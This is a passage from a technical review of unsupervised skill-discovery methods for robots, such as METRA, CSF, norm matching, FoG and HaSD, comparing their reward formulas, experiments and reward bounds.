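They measured coverage and ran two tests of usefulness. In the first, the program chose commands from a goal's encoding without further training, and the score was the fraction of time the agent spent at the goal. This is stricter than counting whether the agent reached the goal, because an agent that runs past it scores little. In the second, another network learned to choose skills for a task. The table lists the clearest differences between the two methods.

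| Test | CSF did better | METRA did better |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Robobin | Quadruped |
| Staying at goals | Ant | Quadruped, Humanoid, Kitchen |
| Choosing skills for a task | Ant, several goals | Quadruped, one goal |

CSF matched METRA's coverage on the other four tasks, and METRA's lead in staying at goals was small. Both methods outperformed DIAYN, DADS, CIC and VISR (an earlier method that uses successor features) in most settings.

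CSF and METRA used different numbers of skill dimensions on some tasks, such as Humanoid, where CSF used eight and METRA used two. CSF was also more sensitive to this choice, so having fewer settings doesn't necessarily make it easier to tune.

### Why the score uses a difference

In CSF, the score is a dot product between z and the difference between the encodings of two states. Zheng and colleagues tried three alternatives on Ant. One used a single network that takes both states as input and produces a vector to multiply with z. The other two replaced the dot product with a Gaussian or a Laplacian kernel. Zheng and colleagues describe the effect of all three on performance as catastrophic. Park and colleagues had reported similar failures in the LSD paper when they removed the difference or the dot product.

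One explanation from Zheng and colleagues is that information about a change of state encourages coverage more than information about a single state does. But neither I(S,S';Z) nor I(S;Z) depends on scale. If one skill stays at −0.1 on the line and the other at +0.1, any pair of consecutive states identifies the command with certainty, although neither skill moves.

The displacement reward uses the difference between encodings, so it rewards only net progress through latent space, and an agent cannot score well by swinging a leg back and forth. The single-network alternative has no such restriction and can give a high score to both halves of every swing. It fails, as one would expect if displacement is essential.

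*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason for using the difference and the dot product. Eysenbach, who worked on DIAYN and CSF, is a co-author. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, CSF's encoder recovers the true state up to a linear transformation, so a fixed matrix can convert the learned coordinates into the true ones, even if the agent saw only images.

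The proof requires skills that an ideal observer could identify from a single step, and commands whose directions span the whole space. It also assumes that every true step has length 1 and that steps cluster around the direction of their command. The theorem therefore assumes movement from the start and doesn't derive large movements from mutual information.

Reizinger and colleagues found that when the encoder had as many dimensions as the true state, a linear map recovered the state well on HalfCheetah, Ant and Quadruped with state coordinates. With images of Quadruped, the fit was still good for single encodings but only moderate for differences between them. On Ant, training with a small fixed set of commands reduced coverage and worsened the fit.

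They also show why random actions can't replace diverse skills. A policy that chooses every action with equal probability ignores the command, so all its skills produce the same average latent step, which can't align with every command.

### The case for METRA's account

METRA had already noted that its objective, before the final simplifications, resembles contrastive learning. It also derives a contrastive lower bound by replacing the average score over random commands with the logarithm of the average exponentiated score. This version resembles CIC with a Lipschitz constraint added, and the paper suggests it as a possible route to another scalable method. CSF's encoder loss is therefore close to an approach that came out of METRA's Wasserstein derivation.

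That derivation also explains the form of the reward. Zheng and colleagues instead take the same reward from METRA and justify it afterwards by removing a term from their bound. Part of their evidence for removing the term is that METRA works without it.

If METRA's limit holds for every possible step, it also ties latent distance to travel time, while CSF's softer penalty does not guarantee this. Only the direction matters for choosing a command, so both methods can use LSD's formula to reach a goal. Zheng and colleagues show that the formula also gives the most probable command under the contrastive discriminator.

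The replacement on Ant shows that an agent can travel far without METRA's hard limit or its Wasserstein derivation. However, the successful variants all used both displacement in a commanded direction and a restraint on stretching the encoder. For these robots, that combination explains the movement better than the choice between two names for the encoder's loss.

Both methods also failed in MiniHack, a grid-based game, when the agent had to navigate five rooms. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the discrete actions, the changing room layouts or the agent's limited view may be the cause. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that METRA failed on a humanoid with many joints unless it was given unlabelled data or restricted to chosen variables. The paper conjectures that existing skill-discovery methods in general would fail there too, but it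 tested only METRA.

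## Asking for a set distance instead of the greatest one

LSD, CSD and METRA all reward the greatest possible movement in the commanded direction. A user can tell such an agent to go east, but not to go slowly, go a short way or stop. In the LSD paper, Park and colleagues note that skills with vector-valued commands mostly move as far as they can, because the objective doesn't depend on the length of the command z. CSD may also miss slow skills, and Park and colleagues suggest learning a range of speeds as future work.

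Two later projects with four-legged robots set a target distance for the robot to travel, so a command for a short distance produces a slow walk. Repetitive movements, such as a walking cycle or a punch, pose a separate problem because they can end where they began and so receive no reward for displacement.

### Why a longer command changes nothing

The displacement reward adds up to Δ·z over an episode, where Δ is the total latent displacement. Doubling the command gives

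Δ·(2z) = 2(Δ·z)

Doubling the command doubles the reward for every behaviour, so the best behaviour stays the same. Suppose a robot on a line can run to 10, walk to 5 or stay at 0, and the encoder is φ(s) = s. Under the command 1, these choices earn 10, 5 and 0. Under the command 2, they earn 20, 10 and 0, and under the command 0.1 they earn 1, 0.5 and 0. Running earns the most in all three cases. Under the command 0, every behaviour earns 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer standing still.

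Soft actor-critic complicates this slightly because it also rewards random actions. That reward has more influence when the displacement reward is small, so a command to travel a very short distance may produce noisier movement rather than a controlled slow walk.

Park and colleagues also see an advantage in this insensitivity to length, because a user can choose a skill by its direction alone. LSD's formula for reaching a goal relies on this and always uses a command of the same length. The drawback is that the command doesn't get shorter as the agent nears the goal, so the agent runs past it, gets a command in the opposite direction and runs back.

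### Matching the length of the command

Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, put back the penalty on length that LSD had dropped. Their method minimizes

½E‖(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) − z‖², subject to ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖ ≤ ‖s_T − s₀‖

The constraint is the same as in LSD, but the latent displacement must now match the command in length as well as direction. This is called norm matching, because "norm" is the mathematical word for a vector's length.

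Given the command 4, the robot on the line now does best by ending at 4, where the loss is zero. Running on to 10 would give a loss of 18. The command 12 is out of reach, so the robot does best by running to 10. Commands that are too long therefore bring back the behaviour seen under LSD. If all the commands are very short, the robot could satisfy them by changing its posture.

The range of commands therefore largely determines how far the robot travels. This may help explain why norm matching worked here, even though coverage fell sharply in the LSD paper's ablation when a squared error replaced the dot product. Commands in the LSD paper averaged about 1.25 in length, while Atanassov and colleagues drew theirs from a disc of radius 50. With episodes of 300 steps, the longest command requires a latent movement of about 0.17 per step, a top speed taken from the most that LSD had achieved in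 an earlier run on the same task.

If the constraint holds, a latent displacement of 50 requires a change of at least 50 in the state. The change can be larger, because the encoder may shrink distances. Atanassov and colleagues acknowledge that every skill could travel much farther than commanded and still satisfy the constraint. They didn't see this in practice, which they attribute to additional rewards for smooth, low-energy movement.

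Training applies the loss to individual steps. With N steps in an episode, the error for one step is

e = ‖N(φ(s') − φ(s)) − z‖²

and the policy's reward is 1/(1 + σe), where σ is a constant. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the step covers exactly z/N. Averaged over an episode, e is at least as large as the squared error for the whole displacement, so reducing it also limits the error at the end.

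The two errors still differ, because the per-step version sets a pace as well as a distance. Suppose an episode has 10 steps and the command is 10. A robot that moves one unit per step has no error of either kind. A robot that moves two units per step for five steps and then stops also ends at 10, but its per-step error is 100 at every step.

### What the robot learned

Atanassov and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation. They ran 1,000 episodes with random commands for each method and recorded the robot's average speed. Almost all the skills from LSD and METRA were fast, whatever the length of the command, as the algebra implies. Norm matching spread the speeds much more evenly between 0 and 3 metres per second.

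The paper describes this as richer coverage. Norm matching adds skills that end at intermediate distances, but the robot's greatest distance was about the same as with LSD and METRA, and its average distance was lower. LSD's robot also passes through nearby places but never stays there. Norm matching took about 15,000 training steps longer to converge, in runs of 100,000, because the encoder has to learn length as well as direction.

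Without the extra rewards or a rule for ending an episode, the robot fell over and rolled around a little. Ending the episode whenever its body touched the ground was enough for it to learn to walk. Rewarding it for keeping its hips and shanks off the ground improved the walk further, but with the full set of rewards the robot was steadier and went farther.

To send the robot to a goal, the program sets z = φ(g) − φ(s), where g is the current state with the robot's position replaced by the target's. LSD would rescale this vector to a fixed length. Here the vector keeps its length, which represents the distance left to the goal and shrinks as the robot approaches. If the program computed z only once, the robot would reach the goal after one episode's worth of steps and walk past it. Recomputing z at every step makes the robot slow down and stop.

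The robot therefore arrives gradually. If it followed every command exactly, each step would cover 1/300 of the remaining latent distance. About 37% of the original distance would remain after 300 steps (six seconds at 50 actions per second), and about 5% after 900 steps.

In simulation, LSD's robot repeatedly overshot its target, and in one run METRA's robot overshot several times and then fell over. The robot trained with norm matching stopped and held its position. Atanassov and colleagues then transferred the policy to a real ANYmal without further training, and the robot walked to two targets in succession, stopping accurately at each. In simulation, adding a third command dimension let the robot also face a requested direction when it arrived. The encoder became harder to train with more dimensions, and the team tested no more than three.

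### Starting with distance and switching to speed

*Divide, Discover, Deploy*, from a team at ETH Zurich, combines norm matching with METRA. Its reward for one step is

r = 1/(1 + σ‖(φ(s') − φ(s)) − z‖²), with σ = 10

METRA already limits a latent step to a length of 1, so a command of length 0.5 means half the longest permitted step, and nobody has to find a number like 50 first.

The team found this reward hard to learn from at the start of training, when latent steps don't yet line up with commands. The formula suggests this is because steps in the right and wrong directions earn similar rewards. For a command of length 1, a step of 0.1 earns 0.11 in the right direction and 0.08 in the wrong one. METRA's reward gives a much clearer signal, with +0.1 and −0.1 for the same steps.

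Training therefore begins with METRA's reward and moves to norm matching as the skills improve. The combined objective is

J = (1 − α)J_METRA + αJ_NM

where J_NM is the norm-matching objective. The weight α depends on the cosine similarity c between latent steps and their commands, which is 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are perpendicular:

- If c is below 0.5, α is 0 and only METRA's objective counts.
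- Between 0.5 and 0.7, α rises in a straight line, so it is 0.5 when c is 0.6.
- Above 0.7, α is 1 and only norm matching counts.

The same weight applies to the encoder's loss and the policy's reward. Commands start at length 1, and the program begins to vary their length during the switch.

A user also divides the state into factors, such as position and heading, and picks a method for each. The team used METRA for position, which can keep growing, and DIAYN for heading, which can't. A further "style" factor rewards the robot for standing in a stable posture, which gives the user a separate way to ask for stillness. Over five training runs, including this factor reduced the share of steps with thigh contact from 4.04% to 0.03%.

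The style factor also raised the average cosine similarity for position from 0.27 to 0.68. The formula for α gives a weight of 0 for the first average and 0.9 for the second. If these averages reflect the similarities during training, the robot would hardly have begun to learn speed control without a hand-written reward for standing well.

In a test of the skills, a second network used them to steer the robot over rough ground to points up to 15 metres away. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal, when its body hit something, or after 30 seconds.

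| Skills used for steering | Goals reached | Body collisions |
|---|---|---|
| METRA for position, DIAYN for heading | 80% | 1% |
| METRA, position and heading together | 30% | 38% |
| METRA for each separately | 9% | 59% |
| DIAYN for each separately | 4% | under 1% |
| Hand-tuned speed controller | 87% | 5% |

The first combination performed almost as well as a controller that engineers had tuned for walking at a requested speed, although success rates varied widely between runs. The comparison supports choosing a method for each factor, but it doesn't isolate the effect of norm matching, so the best evidence for norm matching is still the speed measurements by Atanassov and colleagues. The team also ran the skills on a real robot, where an operator combined commands to make it walk while pitching its body or turn while crouching.

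### Movements that end where they began

A target speed doesn't help with movements that return to their starting point. Over a full cycle, the latent steps average to zero, so the mean squared error under norm matching is at least as large as for standing still.

Rho and colleagues encountered METRA's zero reward for a walking cycle when they tried to base Reference-Grounded Skill Discovery (RGSD) on METRA. RGSD learns from recordings of human movement. They first trained an encoder to place each recording along its own straight line, with consecutive frames one unit apart. But the humanoid's observations are the same at the start and end of a walking cycle, so the encoder would have to place one observation at both ends of the line.

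Adding position to the observation doesn't help the robot learn to wave or shake hands, because those motions don't change its position. Position is the only unbounded part of the state, which explains why it dominated what METRA learned.

A clock can set distances that conflict with METRA's limit of one unit per step, though it seems fairer because it advances equally for every behaviour. At step 100, it places each state 100 units from the start in the direction of its movement, so states from two movements with opposite directions are about 200 units apart. If the humanoid switches from a pose typical of one to a pose typical of the other in a single step, METRA requires those two points to lie within one unit of each other. Rho and colleagues found that such jumps made training highly unstable.

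RGSD therefore uses the same kind of reward as DIAYN. An encoder learns from 20 recordings to map all frames of a given movement to the same direction on a sphere. The policy's reward depends on the angle between the encoding of its current state and the commanded direction. Each frame of a walk can earn the full reward, however often the cycle repeats. The commanded direction comes from a recording in 70% of training episodes and is random in the rest, which lets the humanoid learn variations. It learned to sidestep while turning, for example, after training on recordings of sidestepping in a straight line.

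Rho and colleagues compared how closely each method could reproduce the recordings. When a method had no way to look up the right command, they tried 500 commands and kept the closest match. They scored naturalness by comparing statistics of the generated and recorded movements, where a lower score is better. For running, RGSD scored 9.4, DIAYN 132.0 and METRA 140.3.

RGSD had access to the recordings and METRA and DIAYN did not, so this gap mostly shows how much the recordings help. DIAYN did almost as badly as METRA, so the gap doesn't show that METRA's treatment of cycles caused its poor score. CALM is a fairer comparison because it also imitates recordings. In running, RGSD placed body parts an average of 7.7 centimetres from their recorded positions, compared with 15.0 for CALM, but CALM's movements were more natural in three of the five categories.

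Another method learns cycles without recordings. Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Skill Discovery*, replace the direction z with a number L and ask for a movement that repeats every 2L steps. Their encoder arranges states around a circle of diameter L. It pushes states L steps apart to opposite sides, and limits the distance between consecutive states to

L sin(π/2L)

The ideal length of a latent step is the side of a regular polygon with 2L corners drawn inside the circle. This length hardly changes with L (1.564 for L = 10 and 1.569 for L = 20), so a circle twice as wide takes twice as long to go around. The reward is exp(−κδ²), where κ is a constant and δ is the difference between the actual and ideal step lengths. With L = 20, Ant completed about five cycles in 200 steps, as requested.

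Skills from METRA and CSD tended to cluster in a narrow band of frequencies, while the new method's skills covered a wide one. That variety helped HalfCheetah with irregularly spaced hurdles, where the new method averaged a score of 3.8, compared with 1.9 for METRA. All the methods in this test also got a reward for moving forward, because a reward for rhythm alone doesn't encourage the agent to travel.

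Park and colleagues also added the new reward to METRA's, so that z set the direction and L set the rhythm of the steps. METRA's part of the sum still rewards the greatest distance, so the user can control the gait with L but can't use it to make the agent stop.

### The cost of being able to stop

Norm matching makes LSD somewhat harder to use. A distant goal produces a command longer than any the policy was trained on, as it did for DIAYN on PointEnv, so the user would have to cap the command's length until the robot got closer.

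The reward also no longer measures net progress, so a step back doesn't cancel a step forward. Under the ETH team's formula, with a command of length 1, a step that matches the command earns 1 and its reverse earns 0.02. A robot that rocked back and forth would average 0.51 per step, compared with 0.09 for standing still. Steady progress still earns the most, at 1 per step, but a robot that hasn't yet learned to walk could settle into rocking. Starting with METRA's reward should make this less likely.

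The reward also gives the robot little reason to follow slow commands. If the command has length 0.1, standing still already earns 0.91 out of a possible 1.

A policy that can stop may not stop when the command changes. The ETH team found that robots trained with one command per episode kept performing their first skill and ignored later commands. The team suspects that the policy learned to infer the skill from the robot's state instead of using the command. Drawing new commands several times per episode kept the robot responsive.

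## Telling the agent which distant states to avoid

A target distance lets a user choose how far a robot goes, but not where or in what posture. METRA rewards rolling along the floor as much as running if both cover the same latent distance. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, trained METRA from camera images on Cheetah, a two-legged runner much like HalfCheetah. The robot flipped over in more than 70% of episodes, which could damage real hardware.

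They also marked part of the floor as hazardous, on the right for Cheetah and at the bottom left for Quadruped. METRA's robots explored in every direction and entered both areas, because nothing in METRA's training identified the areas as hazardous.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues proposed FoG (Foundation model Guided skill discovery), which keeps METRA's training but uses a large pretrained model to score how acceptable each state is.

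### Scoring the states

FoG multiplies the displacement reward by the score of the state that the agent enters:

r = f(s') × (φ(s') − φ(s))·z

The score f(s') is 1 if the state is desirable and α if it isn't, where 0 ≤ α < 1. Setting α to 1 would make the method the same as METRA. The main experiments use α = 0, so a step into an undesirable state earns no reward.

If the state is a list of numbers, the researchers describe the task and the coordinates to ChatGPT or Claude before training and have it write, once, a short program that checks whether a state is desirable. For HalfCheetah, the program tests whether a body angle exceeds 90 degrees in either direction. For Ant, it tests whether the y coordinate is positive, so only the northern half of the floor counts as desirable. HalfCheetah rolled over at least half the time with METRA but learned not to with FoG. Ant always headed north with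 FoG.

For camera images, FoG uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP turns the image and two descriptions, such as "the simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "the simulated two-leg robot flips over", into vectors. The score is 1 if the image's vector is closer in direction to the first description's vector than to the second's. To save time, FoG scores every second image and reuses the score for the next. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as with METRA.

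### Flips and hazards

FoG builds on DoDont, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Do's and Don'ts*. They collected four videos of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable behaviour, and trained a classifier on pairs of consecutive frames to tell the two kinds apart. They then multiplied METRA's reward by the classifier's output. On Quadruped, METRA mostly learned to roll, while DoDont learned to run upright in all directions, although the videos showed only a few directions.

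Yang and colleagues compared FoG with DoDont and DoDont+, a variant that uses CLIP to label which video frames are desirable. They trained each method three times on the image-based Cheetah.

| Method | Source of guidance | Episodes with a flip |
|---|---|---|
| METRA | None | Over 70% |
| DoDont+ | Videos sorted by CLIP | 50% |
| DoDont | Videos of good and bad behaviour | Over 35% |
| FoG | Two descriptions compared by CLIP | Fewest of the four |

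All four methods covered similar amounts of ground, so FoG's robot didn't avoid flips by standing still. LSD's robot rarely flipped either, but it hardly moved. The same was true of an agent trained only on CLIP's scores, without the displacement reward.

The 35% figure shows how DoDont does when it has only images of a coloured floor, not how well it can avoid flips in general. Yang and colleagues gave its classifier images with the coloured floor that METRA needs in order to tell locations apart. The classifier learned to use the floor colour instead of the robot's posture, and then gave high scores to flips it hadn't been trained on. Kim and colleagues had anticipated this problem. In their tests of posture, they gave the classifier images with a plain floor and gave the policy state coordinates, and DoDont learned to run while avoiding flips and rolls.

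METRA+ performed best in the hazard tests. It multiplies METRA's reward by a hand-written score of 1 in the safe area and 0 in the hazardous one. Agents trained with FoG strongly preferred the safe area on both robots. DoDont did well on Quadruped but not on Cheetah, where its classifier gave uncertain predictions for the first states of each episode. Yang and colleagues accept that methods using expert demonstrations or a perfect hand-written score could outperform FoG.

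Kim and colleagues also found that a hand-written score worked best for hazardous areas. Posture was harder. When they wrote a score that rewarded running and subtracted a penalty for flipping, Cheetah's ordinary running sometimes triggered the penalty, and the robot didn't learn to run properly. (Yang and colleagues used the same kind of score for METRA+ in the flipping test, but their paper describes its robot as nearly static in one place and as wide-ranging and prone to flips in another.)

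FoG is more appealing when the rule is hard to write down. Yang and colleagues asked for a "twisted" humanoid, then showed ten people pairs of videos from FoG and METRA. The viewers chose FoG's robot as the more twisted one 90% of the time.

### What a score of zero does

A score of zero removes the reward for a step but adds no penalty. Suppose a hazardous strip 10 steps wide lies between the agent and 90 steps of safe floor, with no way around. An agent that crosses earns 0 on the strip and up to 90 beyond it, while one that stops at the edge earns nothing more, so FoG's reward would favour crossing. Its hazard tests don't show whether this happens, because the hazard was off to one side and the robot had little to gain by crossing it.

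*COLLIE* includes a test with a hazardous hole in the floor. Its method multiplies METRA's reward by a weight between 0 and 2, which depends on how close the state lies in latent space to states labelled bad, neutral or good. For most tasks, the method used 40 labelled segments of 20 steps each. A program using the task's rules, rather than people, assigned the labels.

The table shows safe coverage, which is the number of safe cells the robot visits minus the number of unsafe cells it visits, averaged over five training runs. The DoDont column shows results for a version that learned from data collected during training instead of expert videos.

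| Task | METRA | DoDont | COLLIE | Hand-written weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stay in the north | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, stay within a range | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid a hole | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Humanoid, avoid a hole | 22 | 76 | 81 | 75 |

Guidance made a large difference when most of the distant floor was off limits. But with the hole on Ant's floor, METRA scored slightly higher than either method with learned guidance, partly because a small hole contains few cells to subtract from the score. In a separate task that penalized Ant for entering the hole, COLLIE's skills averaged 651 and METRA's 224, although both results varied widely between runs.

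Removing the reward can also stop a robot from learning to move. Yang and colleagues set α = 0 and tried to keep Quadruped from flipping. It flipped in fewer than 20% of episodes but almost always stayed near its starting point. With α = 0.1, it stopped flipping entirely and covered much more ground. On Cheetah, however, raising α to 0.5 or 0.8 led to more flips, so someone has to tune α for each robot.

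Combining two requirements made exploration even harder. When Yang and colleagues tried to get Cheetah to avoid both flipping and the right-hand side of the track, it stopped flipping but still went right.

### Earning twice for the same ground

Under METRA, a round trip earns no net reward because its latent steps add up to zero. Multiplying each step by a different score can make the total reward nonzero.

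A robot could exploit this by moving forward in a desirable state and returning in an undesirable one. Suppose a corridor ends 50 steps from the start, an episode lasts 200 steps, and the encoder measures only position along the corridor. Tipping over and standing up each take 5 steps. The command points towards the end of the corridor, and α is 0.

| Part of the trip | Steps | METRA's reward | FoG's reward |
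|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the end upright | 50 | +50 | +50 |
| Tip over | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Return upside down | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Stand up | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Run to the end again | 50 | +50 | +50 |
| Total | 160 | 50 | 100 |

Under METRA, the second run only makes up for the reward lost on the way back. Under FoG, the robot earns 100, twice as much as it would by running to the end and staying there. With α = 0.1, the return trip loses the robot 5, so the total is 95. Discounting lowers the value of the second run but doesn't reduce it to zero.

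Looping becomes worthwhile only when the robot can no longer make enough progress in the commanded direction, for example because of a wall. On open ground, a robot that kept running for all 160 steps would earn 160, which is more than it would earn by looping.

If the encoder also represents posture, the robot may not need to travel to earn reward. Suppose the encoder places the upright posture one unit ahead of the overturned one in the commanded direction. Falling over would then bring no penalty, because FoG scores the state the robot enters, and getting up would earn a reward of 1. The robot could repeat this until the episode ends.

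COLLIE weights each step by the state the agent leaves, which reverses the problem. A step from safe ground into a hazard gets full weight, while the step back gets little. But COLLIE's weights change gradually across latent space, so a single step over the border would gain less than with a score that jumps from 1 to 0.

These loops follow from the reward formulas, but Yang and colleagues report none. Their Cheetah results are some evidence against them. A robot using the corridor loop would have to flip over on every return trip, and FoG's Cheetah seldom flipped while covering as much ground as METRA's. But its episodes lasted only 200 steps, and there was no wall to encourage looping. The Quadruped that stayed near its starting point is more likely to have been looping. However, raising α to 0.1 got it moving, even though that would have left 90% of a loop's net reward. Lost exploration,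 the explanation Yang and colleagues give, therefore seems more likely.

### Putting the score in the constraint

The displacement reward would keep its cancellation if the score limited the encoder instead of multiplying the reward:

maximize E[Σ (φ(s') − φ(s))·z], subject to ‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ f(s') for each step

A step into an undesirable state would then have a latent length of at most α. The total reward around any closed loop would be zero, whatever encoder the program learned, because the reward itself is unweighted.

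Yang and colleagues present this version as equivalent to the one they use. Their proof defines a rescaled encoder, φ̃(s) = f(s)φ(s). Substituting it into FoG's weighted step gives

f(s')(φ(s') − φ(s)) = φ̃(s') − (f(s')/f(s)) φ̃(s)

The right-hand side equals the ordinary displacement φ̃(s') − φ̃(s) if the score is the same before and after the step. When the robot falls over or gets up, the score changes and the two generally differ. With α = 0, the ratio is undefined when the robot gets up, because f(s) is zero. The corridor also shows that the versions aren't equivalent in general, since only one of them ever rewards a loop.

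Kim and colleagues derived DoDont's reward from a constraint in a similar way. They divided φ(s) by a score that depends on both s and s', so the same state would need a different encoding for each state that could follow it. *COLLIE* uses a similar substitution but calls the two versions only "nearly equivalent".

The constraint has its own drawback, because it can limit the reward for running upright. As with CSD, two states can be no further apart in latent space than the length of the shortest route between them, as the constraint measures length. In the corridor, a robot could tip over, travel upside down without adding to that length, and stand up again. The two ends would then be at most 10 units apart in latent space, so running the 50 steps upright could earn a reward of at most 10. With α = 0.1, the limit would be 15. Training applies the constraint only to steps the robot has taken,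 so the shortcut matters only if the robot has travelled upside down. An untrained robot that tumbles a lot has probably done so.

Kim and colleagues compared the two versions on Quadruped, using videos of running as good examples and random actions as bad ones. With the classifier in the constraint, the robot's running score dropped at first, and it took a long time to stand up again. With the classifier multiplying the reward, the robot learned the desired behaviour from early on. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a score in the constraint affects the policy only after the encoder has learned from it. Free routes through bad states may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

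They also tried adding the classifier's output to METRA's reward. None of the versions they tested on Cheetah worked as well as multiplying the two, and they suggest that addition would need careful tuning to balance them.

### Other sources of guidance

Language Guided Skill Discovery (LGSD) puts its guidance in the constraint by measuring distance with a language model's descriptions of states. Rho and colleagues convert the descriptions of two states into vectors and define the distance as one minus their cosine similarity. If the description doesn't change, the distance is zero and the agent gets no reward for moving. In one test, they wrote four prompts for the Ant robot, one each for the north, south, east and west halves of the floor. Each prompt kept the robot's skills within the intended half.

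The quality of LGSD's distance depends on both the language model and the hand-written rules that describe the robot's state to it. The rules turn the state coordinates into a sentence, and the model has no other information about the state, so the distance can't reflect anything the rules leave out. A change of wording also counts as distance, even if nothing important has changed. Rho and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the model to give the same answer each time and by grouping similar states.

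*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) uses human preferences to guide the agent during training. In its method, HaSD, a person compares two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. HaSD trains a network to predict these choices and adds the network's output, multiplied by a constant, to the displacement reward. The displacement reward still cancels over a round trip, but the preference reward doesn't, so an agent could keep earning reward by staying where people approve of its behaviour.

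HaSD was tested in a circular room with four hazardous patches. After skill discovery, a second network learned to use the skills to reach goals, without any information about where the hazards were.

| Skills | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD almost halved the safety cost of LSD's skills while reaching nearly as many goals. The method in the last row was trained first to satisfy the preferences and then to learn varied skills. It was safer, but missed almost a third of the goals.

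HaSD needs many comparisons. With only 40, its skills were no better aligned with the preferences than LSD's. In most of the experiments, a program supplied the preferences. For one test of human feedback, the researchers made 1,400 comparisons themselves in about an hour, trained a reward network on them, and used that network to supply the preferences during skill training. The results were similar to those with simulated preferences, but noisier.

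Comparisons also reveal little about which behaviours a person wants when several are acceptable. A user who wants a robot to both run and jump has no useful preference between a video of it running and one of it jumping. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, replaced comparisons with labels. In their method, SRSD, a person names the behaviour in each clip or marks it as irrelevant. SRSD then reserves a share of the skills for each named behaviour.

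SRSD combines a contrastive form of mutual information with an exploration bonus and a reward for behaviour that its network identifies as relevant. It doesn't use the displacement reward, so comparing it with HaSD tests the whole method as well as the type of feedback. In a two-dimensional room where the agent had to learn to visit between 2 and 16 target sectors, HaSD's coverage of the sectors fell when there were four or more. SRSD's skills covered them more evenly.

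For a version with four sectors, the researchers provided 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked similar to those learned from simulated labels, even though the human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time. Hussonnois and colleagues think they disagreed mainly because the simulator's hand-written rule didn't match human judgement, for example when a path ended just outside a target sector. Human labels could also differ from simulated ones for COLLIE and HaSD, whose main tests used simulated judges that made no allowance for such near misses.

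If the scores are inaccurate, the robot can enter the states it should avoid and still cover almost as much ground. Yang and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing some of FoG's scores during training on Cheetah. The more scores they reversed, the more often the robot flipped. Reversing half of them left the scores with no information about posture, but coverage fell only from 29 to 26.7. CLIP's scores were also unreliable for individual images, although they followed the right trend over whole episodes.

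FoG also scores each state separately, so even perfectly accurate scores wouldn't differ between a robot's first run down a corridor and its second. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that scoring single states may miss problems with how a behaviour unfolds, and suggest scoring sequences of states instead.

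## How large the reward can grow under each method

Because the distance-maximizing methods reward an agent for going farther, it is natural to call their reward unbounded. The word can mean at least four things:

- The total reward has no finite maximum.
- The agent always earns more by going farther, so it never has enough distance.
- The target moves, because training changes what counts as far as the agent learns.
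- The pursuit continues across episodes, so what the agent does in one episode affects what it can earn in the next.

A reward can keep increasing with distance and still have a ceiling. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/(1 + x) for travelling x metres. It gets 0.5 for 1 metre, 0.91 for 10 and 0.99 for 100. Going farther always increases the reward, but the reward never reaches 1.

The papers give the reward formulas but mostly don't include limits on the total reward. The limits in this section are derived from those formulas, not measured.

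The size of the reward also means little on its own. In the manipulation experiments for CSD, Park and colleagues multiplied the rewards of both CSD and LSD by 500 before training the policy on them. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* rescales each skill reward using a running average. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change which behaviour earns the most displacement reward, but it does change the relative weight of soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions. The limits given here omit such constants.

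### LSD and METRA

Under LSD's constraint, an episode's total reward is at most

‖z‖ × ‖s_T − s₀‖

A robot can change its state by only a limited amount in each step. If that limit is L, the total reward over T steps is at most ‖z‖LT, and walls or joint limits may lower the maximum. The maximum is therefore finite, but a longer episode, a faster robot or a larger room can raise it. Recording every coordinate in smaller units can also raise it, since this makes the numbers larger without changing the robot's best behaviour.

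METRA allows each latent step a length of at most 1, so T steps can't cover a latent distance of more than T. The latent distance between two states also can't exceed their temporal distance. If the constraint holds exactly, the total is at most

‖z‖ × min(T, D)

where D is the temporal distance from the start to the farthest state the agent can reach. (If the way back is quicker, the time it takes to return is what counts.) The total has no finite maximum only if both the episode and the world are endless.

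In the METRA experiments, Park and colleagues used commands of length 1 and episodes of 200 steps for Ant, so the total reward can't exceed 200. For Quadruped and the humanoid, it can't exceed 400. Discrete skills have slightly longer command vectors, with length √(N/(N−1)) for N skills, so the limit is about 207 for HalfCheetah (16 skills, 200 steps) and about 51 for the kitchen (24 skills, 50 steps).

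If METRA's training limits only the average squared step, as Zheng and colleagues argue, a single episode could exceed these figures. But the average reward per step couldn't exceed 1 on the data used to fit the encoder, because the average of a set of lengths is never more than the square root of the average of their squares. CSF has no strict limit on each step, but at the step length its encoder favours, about 0.4 in two dimensions, 200 steps in the commanded direction would give a total reward of about 80.

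The reward also changes differently under LSD and METRA when a robot gets faster. Suppose a robot walks 5 centimetres per time step, or 10 metres in 200 steps, and then learns to run twice as fast. If LSD's encoder measures position in metres, the total reward rises from 10 to 20 and stays there.

METRA's encoder can stretch walking steps to length 1 because training applies the constraint only to steps the robot has taken. Walking therefore earns 200. When the robot first runs, its latent steps have length 2 and the total rises to 400. This breaks the constraint, so training scales down the encoder's output until running earns 200 and walking earns 100. METRA's target can therefore move during training, even though the true temporal distance between two places never changes.

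### A corridor

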